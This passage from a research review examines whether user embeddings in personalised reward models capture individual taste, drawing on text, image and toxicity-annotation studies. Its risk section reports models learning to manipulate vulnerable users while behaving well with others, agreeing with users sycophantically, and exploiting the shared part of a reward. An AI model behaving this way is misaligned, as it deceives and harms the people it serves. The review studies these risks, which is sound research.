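The frozen reward model is another limitation. It was trained to predict what people in general prefer, so it may only faintly represent the qualities on which people disagree. That would fit Barreto and colleagues' finding that adding user weights to features learned from pooled data did no better than a population model. The TL;DR results are also consistent with this, as the version of PAL that left its language model unchanged was 13 points less accurate for known users. However, Chen and colleagues found that another frozen language model, DistilBERT, roughly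 matched P-RLHF on the same task. The null result therefore needs to be repeated with other reward models, and with one whose internal layers can adapt to individual users.

The personal deviations are also linear: each applies a fixed set of weights to the numbers that represent a response. Suppose someone likes short answers about cooking and long ones about history. A linear deviation can express this only if the reward model already represents length differently for the two subjects. Otherwise the two preferences cancel out, and the person appears not to care about length.

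Too little data per person is a plausible explanation for the results on PRISM but not on Community Alignment, where a typical user had about 135 training pairs. Meta Reward Modeling and VRF found small gains for new users on PRISM, though these may have come partly from better scores shared by all users.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, linear adjustments to one reward model's representation, learned from up to a few hundred choices per person, did not noticeably improve average accuracy. Most weighted-sum designs for user embeddings make adjustments of this kind, so the result seriously weakens claims that such embeddings capture taste in these datasets. The paper states that its results do not rule out individual preferences.

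### Giving a language model a rater's own examples

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, found some evidence of individual differences using prompts instead of embeddings. Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose one response or "neutral". Twenty-one judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness, including ten who did both. Each made 100 judgements per task, and three annotators judged each pair. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

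A language model then received one to eight of a rater's judgements in its prompt and predicted that rater's judgements of 60 other pairs. Some prompts also included the spoken explanations or a log of mouse and keyboard activity. To check whether it mattered whose examples the model saw, He and colleagues compared these predictions with ones based on other raters' examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
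|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| Other raters' | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| None | 49.6% | 45.2% |

These scores are averages over four language models and several kinds of prompt, and random guessing would score 33%. The first two rows cover only the 84% of cases in which the comparison was possible, so the third row is not exactly comparable. Scores were higher with a rater's own examples than with other raters' examples, by 4.4 points on helpfulness and 2.8 on harmlessness (before rounding). They were higher for 20 of the 21 helpfulness raters and 15 of the 21 harmlessness raters.

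This is an identifiability gap, and it overstates the benefit of personalisation for helpfulness. Predictions were worse with other raters' examples than with no examples, and this harm accounts for roughly half of the 4.4 points. Over all pairs, using a rater's own examples instead of none improved predictions by only 1.4 points for helpfulness and 2.8 for harmlessness.

Even this improvement may not reflect individual taste, because any rater's examples can teach a model that "neutral" is a common answer. Without examples, the language models almost never answered "neutral", while the annotators did so for 31% of pairs on helpfulness and 44% on harmlessness. He and colleagues also tried always predicting each rater's most frequent answer, which requires no information about the responses. The language models did 4.2 points better than this rule on helpfulness, which was not a statistically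 significant advantage, and 1.9 points worse on harmlessness.

How often a person answers "neutral" seems to be a stable habit. For the ten people who did both tasks, their rates on the two tasks correlated at 0.73. The prompts balanced neutral and non-neutral examples where possible, so a model couldn't rely on counting the neutral answers, but it could still learn how close two responses had to be before a rater called them equal. For two helpfulness raters who rarely answered "neutral", He and colleagues removed that option from the predictions. This may have inflated the advantage for those two, but it can't explain the positive results for 18 others.

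He and colleagues interpret an advantage that grows with more examples as a sign of real personalisation. The advantage did grow for harmlessness, from zero with one example to four points with eight. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and stayed between four and five.

When a rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged a pair, the language models gave that rater's exact answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. When the models departed from the majority answer in these cases, they picked the rater's answer over the remaining alternative 62% to 63% of the time. These figures suggest that the models captured something about the individual rater, but a model might also depart from the majority more often on difficult pairs, regardless of whose examples it is given. The comparison with other raters' examples is more convincing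 because it keeps the pair the same.

The spoken explanations helped more than the extra activity logs. Accuracy on helpfulness was 50.1% with judgements alone, 53.7% with explanations and 49.2% with logs. Explanations can reveal a criterion that would take many choices to infer, such as a rater's dislike of answers that ignore part of the question. But annotators needed about five minutes per pair to explain a judgement, compared with less than a minute to make it.

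These results are compatible with the null result of *Reward Basis Decomposition*. If raters differ partly in how readily they answer "neutral", pairwise data without that option can't show this directly, and the difference wouldn't change which response a person prefers. The language models could also interpret a rater's explanations, while the embeddings learned only from choices. He and colleagues' experiment therefore gives some reason to think that individual judgements contain a learnable pattern, but not that an embedding trained on choices would find it.

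### Adding a written profile

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about a person helps reward models choose the right answer for them. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the items on the list and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

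Without any information about the user, the best existing model chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. With the user's list, Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99%. The information that distinguishes the answers is therefore very useful when a model has it in plain words, but it is harder to infer from a profile based on the user's earlier questions.

Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model, including versions of VPL and PAL, with and without a profile. They tested each on three subject areas and ran the experiment with two language models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, and average accuracy across all 15 rose by 2.1 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the profile improved accuracy in 5 of 15 cases, and average accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

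PAL gained the most from the bigger model, with its accuracy rising from near 50% to between 52% and 57%. The smaller standard Bradley–Terry model without the profile was the most accurate of these trained models in all three subject areas, at 69% to 71%. However, the comparison may understate the value of user information, because Ma and colleagues describe this version as still receiving some context about the user.

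The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test an embedding learned from a person's repeated choices. Ma and colleagues had to replace PAL's per-user weights with a network that predicts them from the user's profile. The users also never chose between the two answers themselves. The results show that models can fail to use relevant information about a person. This is another reason why a null result with embeddings doesn't prove that people have the same tastes.

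## Evidence from image ratings and subjective text labels

In a study by Leder and colleagues, individual taste accounted for most of the consistent variance in ratings of abstract art, so images are a promising place to look for it. People also disagree about whether a comment is toxic or offensive, and for several years researchers have been training models to predict individual annotators' labels.

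In the most informative image study, the user embedding improved predictions by about two percentage points for known users and made them slightly worse for new ones. Knowing who the rater is can improve predictions for text a lot, but the models in those studies predict absolute labels, so much of the gain could come from learning how lenient each rater is.

### PAMELA, a model of individual taste in images

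Maerten and colleagues' PAMELA dataset contains 5,077 images from the recent image generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and covers art, fashion, design and photography. Fifteen people rated each image, and each person rated 365 on average.

The model receives the image and its prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the user's demographics, and a learned embedding for each known user. Existing networks that stay fixed during training turn all but the user embedding into vectors. A small transformer then combines these vectors with the embedding to predict the rating. The training data also include two older sets of ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

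For a new user, the model builds a profile by averaging the vectors of 15 images they rated, with more weight on those they rated highly. It then finds the five known users with the most similar profiles and mixes their embeddings.

The profile depends on which images a person happened to see as well as on what they liked. Suppose someone rates eight landscapes and seven portraits, giving each landscape twice the rating of each portrait. Landscapes then make up about 70% of the profile. Someone who saw 70% landscapes and liked everything equally would have about the same profile. With only 15 images, the random selection of images could affect the profile as much as the person's taste.

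### Why the lead over HPSv3 does not isolate the embedding

For 27 new users, the model ordered 66.3% of image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's general preferences between images. Maerten and colleagues calculated accuracy within each user's own ratings and then averaged over users, so the difference cannot be explained by some users rating more generously than others.

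But the two models differ in much more than the embedding. HPSv3 was not trained on PAMELA, while Maerten and colleagues' model was trained on 50,222 ratings of images from the same generators, given on the same slider. It also received the image descriptions and the users' demographics. A population model with the same training data and image descriptions might have performed as well.

The choice of settings also inflates the headline accuracy. Maerten and colleagues report results for 11 combinations of how many ratings to take from each new user and how many known users to mix, and their headline figure is the best of these on the test set. The 11 combinations averaged 65.0%, and three scored below HPSv3. Taking 20 ratings from each new user instead of 15 lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 65.1%. More information about a person should not make predictions worse, so differences of about one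 percentage point may be mostly chance.

One result does favour personalisation. When Maerten and colleagues blanked out the user information and predicted average ratings, their model ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.7% for HPSv3, so it doesn't seem to be much better at predicting average ratings. However, a model trained without user information might have done better, as one did in Romanova and colleagues' news experiment.

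### The embedding helps known users but not new ones

In an appendix, Maerten and colleagues ran a better test by leaving out one input at a time. The table shows the share of pairs that each version of the model ordered correctly, averaged over PAMELA and the two older datasets.

| Version of the model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without the prompt | 74.6% | 69.8% |
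| Without demographics | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without image descriptions | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| Without the user embedding | 71.2% | 71.9% |

For known users, the embedding adds 2.0 points. Leniency doesn't affect this measure, so the gain is some of the better evidence that an embedding can learn taste from real people's ratings, although Maerten and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The true value of knowing who is rating could be higher, because the version without the embedding still receives demographics, and an unusual combination of age, nationality and education can single out one person in a small group. No version leaves out both the embedding and the demographics.

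For new users, the version without the embedding was 1.3 points more accurate than the full model. Maerten and colleagues suggest that this version relies more on demographics, which carry over to new people. Another possible reason is that the mixed embedding represents a new user's taste poorly, and the full model gives it too much weight because it was trained on known users' own embeddings.

They chose the full model because, among the versions with an embedding, its accuracy differed least between known and new users. But accuracy can be similar for both groups and still be low for new users. If the pattern in the table also holds for PAMELA alone, the model beat HPSv3 on new users despite its embedding.

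Maerten and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of images that divided users. It correctly predicted 61.4% of these choices for known users and 55.2% for new ones. They compare these figures with the 50% expected from random guessing. A population model could exceed 50% by predicting the majority's choice for everyone. If ten of 15 people prefer one image, for example, its prediction is correct for 67% of them. Maerten and colleagues do not report a population model's accuracy on these pairs, so 55.2% is not clear evidence of personalisation.

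### Images optimised for one person and for someone else

Maerten and colleagues then used the model to personalise new images. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator rendered them, and the preference model scored the images for a particular user. The best prompt became the starting point for the next round.

Six known users took part in the study, which used 18 prompts and collected 7,650 comparisons. Participants did not know how the images had been made. Maerten and colleagues summarised the choices as scores on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. On the usual version of this scale, an image that leads another by $d$ points wins with probability

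$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Images optimised for the viewer scored 1065, images optimised for other participants scored 1038, and the original images scored 1016. These scores imply that viewers would prefer the version optimised for them to someone else's about 54% of the time, and to the original about 57% of the time. Optimising for another participant produced 22 points of the 49-point gain over the original, and optimising for the viewer added the other 27.

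This is an identifiability gap measured with people's own choices between finished images, which is rare in this field. The study doesn't measure the utility gap, because it has no images optimised for the average user with the same model. Such images might have scored higher than 1038, perhaps as high as 1065, because an image made for another person may include things that only that person likes. Images optimised with HPSv3 scored only 959, below the originals, but they came from a different model, so they can't replace the missing comparison. Six people are also too few to show how widely the result applies.

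When Maerten and colleagues repeated the optimisation for a user, both runs produced similar images. One user got a misty forest both times, and another got warm afternoon light. The model's scores therefore guide the optimisation consistently for each user, but this doesn't show that the user likes the resulting images.

### Pick-a-Pic and the case for a population model

Pick-a-Pic is a much larger collection, with about 800,000 pairs of images and 5,000 users. It records choices instead of ratings, so differences in leniency between users cancel out. Three groups have used it to test personalised models, and all three beat their baselines, but none of their main comparisons isolates the effect of information about the user.

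Chen and colleagues compared PAL, their prototype-based model, with PickScore, an established population model. They first removed the 58% of test pairs that overlapped with PickScore's training data. On the remaining pairs, PAL correctly predicted 70.5% of known users' choices, compared with 68.0% for PickScore. But PAL also beat PickScore when PAL had only one prototype, which gives every user the same ideal and so allows no personalisation. PAL's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the part of the model that all users share.

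Chen and colleagues tested whether PAL could find individual taste by tinting some of the images and making one group of users prefer red tones and the other blue. With equal numbers of tinted and original pairs, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a population model. PAL can learn a strong difference between two groups, so the real choices in Pick-a-Pic probably contain no difference of that size.

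Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, gave a vision-language model eight of a user's past choices and asked which of two new images the user would like. It also has a few learned vectors, called preference tokens, but these are the same for every user, so the past choices are its only information about the individual. The model was right 61.7% of the time for 70 test users, compared with 57.7% for PickScore. (These figures are not comparable with Chen and colleagues', because the test pairs differ.)

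The four-point gain has other possible causes. Mo and colleagues' model has eight billion parameters and PickScore has about one billion, so the larger model may just be better at evaluating images. Its accuracy also held up well when it received fewer past choices, as expected if those choices contributed little. Testing it with another user's choices, or training it without any, would show whether they caused the gain.

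Mo and colleagues also asked ten human experts to study a user's past choices and predict new ones. In 200 test cases, the experts were right 57.6% of the time and the model 60.5%. The gap is within sampling error, but both figures show that a few past choices reveal little about the next one in this dataset.

In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to respond directly to a user embedding. The embedding is the internal state of a vision-language model after it processes four of the user's past choices. To check that these embeddings differ between people, they trained a classifier to identify which of 300 users an embedding came from. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. However, the embedding is also based on the prompts, which Pick-a-Pic's users wrote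 themselves, so the classifier could have recognised people by what they asked for rather than by which images they preferred.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the personalised image over one from the original generator, Stable Cascade, for 83% of known users and 78% of new ones. But Stable Cascade was not trained on Pick-a-Pic, so some of this advantage could come from learning what people in general like. A separate experiment with simulated users shows the size of that effect. One simulated user always preferred the image that scored higher on an older version of HPSv3. For this user, the personalised images won 93% of comparisons with Stable Cascade but only 80% with a generator trained on everyone's choices. Dang and colleagues don't report a win rate against the latter generator for real users.

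The dataset may be part of the problem. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) argue in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* that Pick-a-Pic was designed to capture general preferences and lacks distinct variation between users. Chen and colleagues make a similar point, and their one-prototype result supports it. But the objection is hard to check because each image has only about two ratings.

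Lee, Heo and Lee built an alternative, PIGBench, in which 75 people ranked sets of four images. The images in each set interpret the same short prompt in different ways, and the researchers removed sets on which people seemed unlikely to disagree. These choices make PIGBench a more sensitive test of whether a method can find individual taste, but they also mean its results will overstate how much taste matters for ordinary images.

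### What a text label reveals about its annotator

Research on toxic and offensive text has used annotator embeddings for longer. In a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace them to work by Kocoń and colleagues in 2021. They write the general form as

$$p(y_{ij} \mid h_i, e_j) = \mathrm{Softmax}\big(\phi(h_i, e_j)\big)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for text $i$, $e_j$ is the embedding of annotator $j$, and $\phi$ is a learned function that gives each possible label a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

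These models predict an absolute label, such as "toxic" or 3 out of 4, so leniency matters much more than it does for choices. Suppose the average person rates three comments 1, 2 and 3 for toxicity. A strict annotator rates them 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one rates them 0, 1 and 2. If a rating of 2 or more counts as toxic, the strict annotator labels all three comments toxic and the lenient one labels only the third toxic. A model without annotator information predicts the average ratings, so it gets one label wrong for each person. Adding one number per annotator corrects every label, even though both people rank the comments in the same order.

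Learning a reader's leniency can still be useful, because whether a content filter should hide a comment depends on how much the reader tolerates. But learning leniency is evidence only that a model captures a person in the weak sense.

Davani and colleagues (2022) gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared language model instead of an embedding. Embeddings are easier to use with thousands of annotators because each additional person needs only one more vector. Jury Learning, by Gordon and colleagues (2022), combines an embedding of the text with embeddings of the annotator and their demographic groups to predict how each individual would vote. The developer decides who sits on the "jury" whose predicted votes determine the outcome. Its predictions of individual toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were off by 0.61 points on average.

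### Text descriptions of annotators against learned vectors

*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) took the dataset used for Jury Learning and compared several ways of using annotator information. Each annotator in the dataset rated 20 texts and answered a survey about their background, social media use and views on toxic content.

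The first method learned a vector for each annotator, as in collaborative filtering, and fed it into the final layers of a language model. The average error was 0.80, barely better than 0.81 without the vectors. But both models already received the annotator's past ratings, survey answers and demographics, so the vectors could add less new information. Twenty ratings per person is also very little data for learning a vector from scratch.

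Two other methods worked better. One put the annotator's information into the prompt of a chatbot model (GPT-3.5 or Mistral). The other used a text-embedding model to turn that information and the comment into a vector, then trained a small network to predict the rating. The table shows their average errors.

| Information about the annotator | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
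|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Past ratings | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings and survey | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The best result, 0.61, equals Jury Learning's. Past ratings helped more than demographics in every column. But past ratings also directly reflect how lenient someone is, and Jaggi and colleagues don't compare their methods with a model that uses only each annotator's average rating. The lower errors could therefore come from capturing leniency, taste or both.

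Adding demographics to the survey and past ratings gained only 0.01 for three of the four models. The large embedding model gained 0.08, but its results are erratic, since adding the survey to past ratings made its predictions worse.

### Do demographics add anything to identity?

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information improves the predictions of a model that already receives each annotator's identity. If annotators of the same age or gender judged texts alike, demographics could substitute for learning about each person. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour describes each of its members.

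They started with Davani and colleagues' design, which has one output layer per annotator, and trained it on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. They then added an extra layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for example, shared a layer. As a control, they randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes, which added just as many parameters but no demographic information.

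The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women, the macro-F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and counts rare and common labels equally. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant. The smallest groups had very noisy scores, so the experiment could have missed an effect for them.

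In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked what a model learns from demographics when it cannot identify the annotator. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on five tasks: judging how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text is. The data contained 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. The model received the text alone, or the text with the annotator's demographics, ID number or both.

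For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave practically no improvement over the text alone.

These two results seem to conflict, because if the model had learned how demographics relate to people's judgments of texts, demographics should also help it predict the judgments of new people. Orlikowski and colleagues explained the difference by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of age, gender, race and education with annotators who shared a common one. Demographics mostly helped with the unique annotators, because the model was using the combination as an ID and had learned little about the groups themselves.

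PAMELA fits this pattern. Removing demographics didn't lower accuracy for known users, whose embeddings the model had, but lowered it by 0.3 points for new users.

Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, that demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse than using the text alone. Most tests also use broad demographic categories and general content. Demographics may matter more when a text attacks a group that some annotators belong to.

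The success of the ID number is surprising because writing the user's ID in the prompt did not help in Dong and colleagues' experiments with pairwise choices. A possible explanation is that Orlikowski and colleagues' model had to predict absolute labels, where leniency matters, and leniency is much easier to associate with a number than detailed taste is. Their results for offensiveness support this explanation. Most labels in that task are the same, and the model that saw only the text predicted that label almost every time. An ID could improve the score simply by showing which annotators use the rarer labels. Their main experiments don't separate leniency from taste, because they include no comparison with a per-annotator offset and don't test whether the model orders two texts correctly for the same annotator.

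Orlikowski and colleagues report that Deng and colleagues (2023), who learned embeddings of annotators and their labelling patterns, also found no gain over the text alone for annotators who were not in the training data.

### Recent results that do not score individuals

Some newer studies can't settle the question because they don't test predictions for each person. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model with specialised components for demographic groups. The model beat earlier ones at predicting safety ratings of chatbot conversations and did about as well as them on toxicity and politeness. But its error measure compares each text's average predicted rating with its average real rating, and averaging largely cancels individual differences. A second measure compares the spread of predicted and real ratings, which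 tests how well the model predicts the amount of disagreement but not who disagrees with whom.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how often they gave the same labels. In one dataset, 11 annotators became three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, modelling these groups worked better than modelling each annotator separately. One likely reason is that some annotators provided too little data to model individually. In one of the emotion datasets, some labelled as few as three texts. However, they scored every method by how well it predicted the *majority* label. Pooling annotators smooths out their unusual judgements, which helps on that test even if it makes predictions for individuals worse.

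## Risks of learning preferences person by person

A user embedding that improves held-out accuracy can still be unsafe to use. For example, a personal score can reward flattery, and a stored embedding can reveal things a person never disclosed. Some of these harms can occur even if the embedding doesn't improve predictions. Researchers have measured several of them, but mostly in systems that use separate models or written profiles instead of embeddings.

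### Lost safety and reasoning

Fine-tuning a model on one person's choices can damage abilities it already had, because training on those choices may do nothing to preserve them. Dong and colleagues call this loss the "personalization tax". They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a model ranks the better of two prepared answers higher. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the model became better at predicting users' choices, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. On Reddit TL;DR, both kinds of score stayed about the same.

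The experiment fine-tuned a separate model for each user, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of adding embeddings to a shared model. In a shared model, one person's unusual choices affect the common parameters less, which could reduce the damage. If the reward model stays frozen and only the users' weights are trained, the reward model can't lose what it learned earlier, but a user's weights could still rank an unsafe answer first.

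Dong and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the original, so personalisation may not have caused the decline. Fine-tuning on everyone's choices might have had the same effect. Both datasets that showed large declines also used simulated users. To measure any decline from per-user embeddings, researchers could run RewardBench with each user's embedding, compare the results with those of a population model trained on the same choices, and report the worst result as well as the average.

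### Training can exploit the part of the score that everyone shares

Training a system on a personalized score can make its output less tailored to each user. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recommend Amazon products. They first trained it to predict the next product in customers' histories. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a separate, frozen model that predicts how well a product suits a particular history.

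After reinforcement learning, the language model's top recommendations for 15,750 test users included 837 different beauty products, down from 1,317. For sports products, the number fell from 840 to 169. The loss of variety in beauty products didn't show up in accuracy, since the correct next product was among the top ten recommendations for 8.5% of users before and 8.4% after.

The frozen scorer contained information about individual users. When it ranked the products directly, its top choices included 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products. A recommender that always picked each user's highest-scoring product would therefore have become more varied.

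To find the cause, Li, Dong and colleagues split the score for user $u$ and item $i$ into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

Here $m(i)$ is the item's average score across many users' histories, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is this user's deviation from that average. Training on the average alone left 32 different beauty products as top recommendations, while training on the deviation alone left 1,830. Doubling the weight of the average in the full score reduced the number from 837 to 358. These experiments show that the average contributes to the collapse, but not why the model learns to rely on it. One possible reason is that recommending a product with a high average is rewarded for most users, so the model can increase its reward without learning how histories relate to products.

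Comparing outputs for one person cancels that rater's offset but leaves each item's average in the reward. Subtracting the item averages restored much of the variety. Dividing by the spread of each item's scores as well raised the number of different top sports products from 169 to 1,652. Making the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times as strong changed that number by at most about 23.

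Subtracting the average would be risky for a chatbot, because the average is the part of the score that rewards accuracy and safety for everyone. Developers could instead track both parts of the score during training and check whether the final system still gives different answers to people with different tastes.

### Agreeing with the user

If a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, their embedding may represent this tendency as a preference. Training a system on scores computed with that embedding would then make it agree with them more. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers.

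On average, people only slightly prefer responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. That difference of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

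These averages don't show how much individuals differ. An average could be near zero even if some people like agreement and others dislike it, and an embedding could learn that difference.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open model families and found that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. But a personal score could still strengthen sycophancy that the model already has.

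The most direct evidence about personalisation comes from written profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues created 3,298 messages in which fictional users make questionable claims, and sent them to 14 language models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while another user's profile made little difference. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was only 3.87 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated the profile from the message.

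The difference in results between the right and wrong profiles shows that the models responded to information about the user. But the messages were designed to get the models to agree with that particular user, so the increase may be smaller in ordinary use.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied 38 college students who had used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers had models generate personal advice with and without information from these conversations. Adding a memory profile increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Part of the effect may not come from personal information, since synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also increased agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

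Condensing a person's history may make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five language models and found that the models were more sycophantic with them than when reading the plain chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. The experiments did not test embeddings, but an embedding condenses a history even further, so it might keep someone's fondness for agreement but lose the occasions when they welcomed a correction.

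Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. *PersistBench* (2026) tests systems on objective questions while their memory contains the user's false or extreme beliefs. Researchers could test these safeguards in a similar way, by scoring answers to factual questions with many users' embeddings and checking that the correct answer always ranks first.

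### Manipulation and echo chambers

Some people may reward a model for manipulating them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

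A user embedding could make targeted manipulation easier by encoding which users respond well to manipulative tactics. An average over all users could also miss the problem, because a system that manipulated the vulnerable 2% every time and nobody else would have an overall rate of only 2%. Developers therefore need to examine the worst-treated users separately. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it.

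The claim that personalisation creates echo chambers rests more on argument than on measurement. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that selective exposure could polarise society. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which a system shows people what it expects them to like and then learns from their choices among those options. For example, someone who is never shown detailed answers can't reveal a preference for them.

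Jain and colleagues measured part of this process. Participants rated on a four-point scale how well a model's political explanations reflected their views. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model had correctly inferred a participant's views from their conversations. This shows that models can mirror people's opinions, but not that mirroring makes those opinions more extreme or reduces contact with other views over time.

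One remedy is to occasionally show people responses outside their predicted taste, although this somewhat reduces immediate satisfaction. The Amazon experiment shows a different kind of narrowing, in which many people receive the same recommendations. A system can have both problems, so developers should measure variety within each user's outputs as well as across users.

### What an embedding reveals

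People's choices correlate with their personal characteristics, so an embedding can reveal a characteristic that was never in the training data. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to infer users' gender and age from their recommender-system embeddings. The classifier learned from 80% of users, whose characteristics were known, and was tested on the rest.

On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the classifier inferred users' gender with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When sorting users into three age bands, it reached 57% to 62%, compared with 33% for guessing. The risk depends on the data. On one music dataset, the classifier inferred gender with 62% to 68% accuracy but did no better than guessing on age.

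Protecting private attributes such as gender can make recommendations less accurate. Adding noise to the embeddings of one MovieLens model reduced the share of users whose test film appeared in its top ten recommendations from 10.6% to 1.5%. A classifier could still infer gender with 73% accuracy, almost as high as without the noise. RAID instead trains the embeddings of different groups to have similar distributions. It reduced gender inference on MovieLens to chance and lowered recommendation accuracy by about 6% on average across the datasets. But on a larger music dataset, the classifier could still infer gender from one RAID-protected model with 64% accuracy.

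Embeddings can also reveal attitudes. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) gave each author their own token in a language model and trained its vector on that author's posts. These vectors share a space with word vectors, so the researchers could measure whether an author's vector was closer to one list of words or another. On an extremist forum, the authors' vectors aligned strongly with lists of slurs and drifted to the political right as the authors kept posting. A similar analysis might work on P-RLHF, which also puts user embeddings in a language model's input space, although it learns those embeddings from people's choices instead of their writing.

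Keeping a user's embedding secret doesn't fully protect their privacy, because personalised outputs can also reveal information about them. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports up to 76% accuracy in inferring gender on MovieLens. That figure may overstate the leak, because about 72% of the people in the dataset are men, so always guessing "male" would be nearly as accurate unless the test set was balanced.

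*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The attacker in this paper is an outsider, such as a service provider, who communicates with a person's AI agent but can't see its memory. For example, the attacker might ask the agent to pick a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and then to arrange catering. If the agent chooses vegetarian food both times, its user is probably vegetarian.

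Across four benchmarks, the method scored 0.62 at recovering the stored information, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The best earlier attack scored 0.10. In a smaller comparison, choosing each question based on the previous answers scored 0.65, while a fixed sequence of about the same number of questions scored 0.28. Defences that filtered the agent's responses left much of the information recoverable, and stricter controls also made the agent less useful.

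These agents stored memories as text or graphs, but the same reasoning applies to embeddings. An embedding that never changes the model's outputs can't leak information through them, but it could still reveal personal information to someone who obtained the embedding itself.

### The cost of an anonymous embedding

A fixed embedding also works as an identifier, even if the system removes the user's name. In *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers*, Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025) address this by keeping a distribution of embeddings on each person's phone. The phone draws a new embedding from this distribution each time it sends text to the server.

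They tested the method on predicting ratings from the text of Kindle reviews by 1,435 people. The table averages results over three language models.

| Embedding | Accuracy | Embeddings attributed to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | – |
| Fixed | 80.0% | 0% |
| Random, standard deviation 0.3 | 78.8% | 71% |

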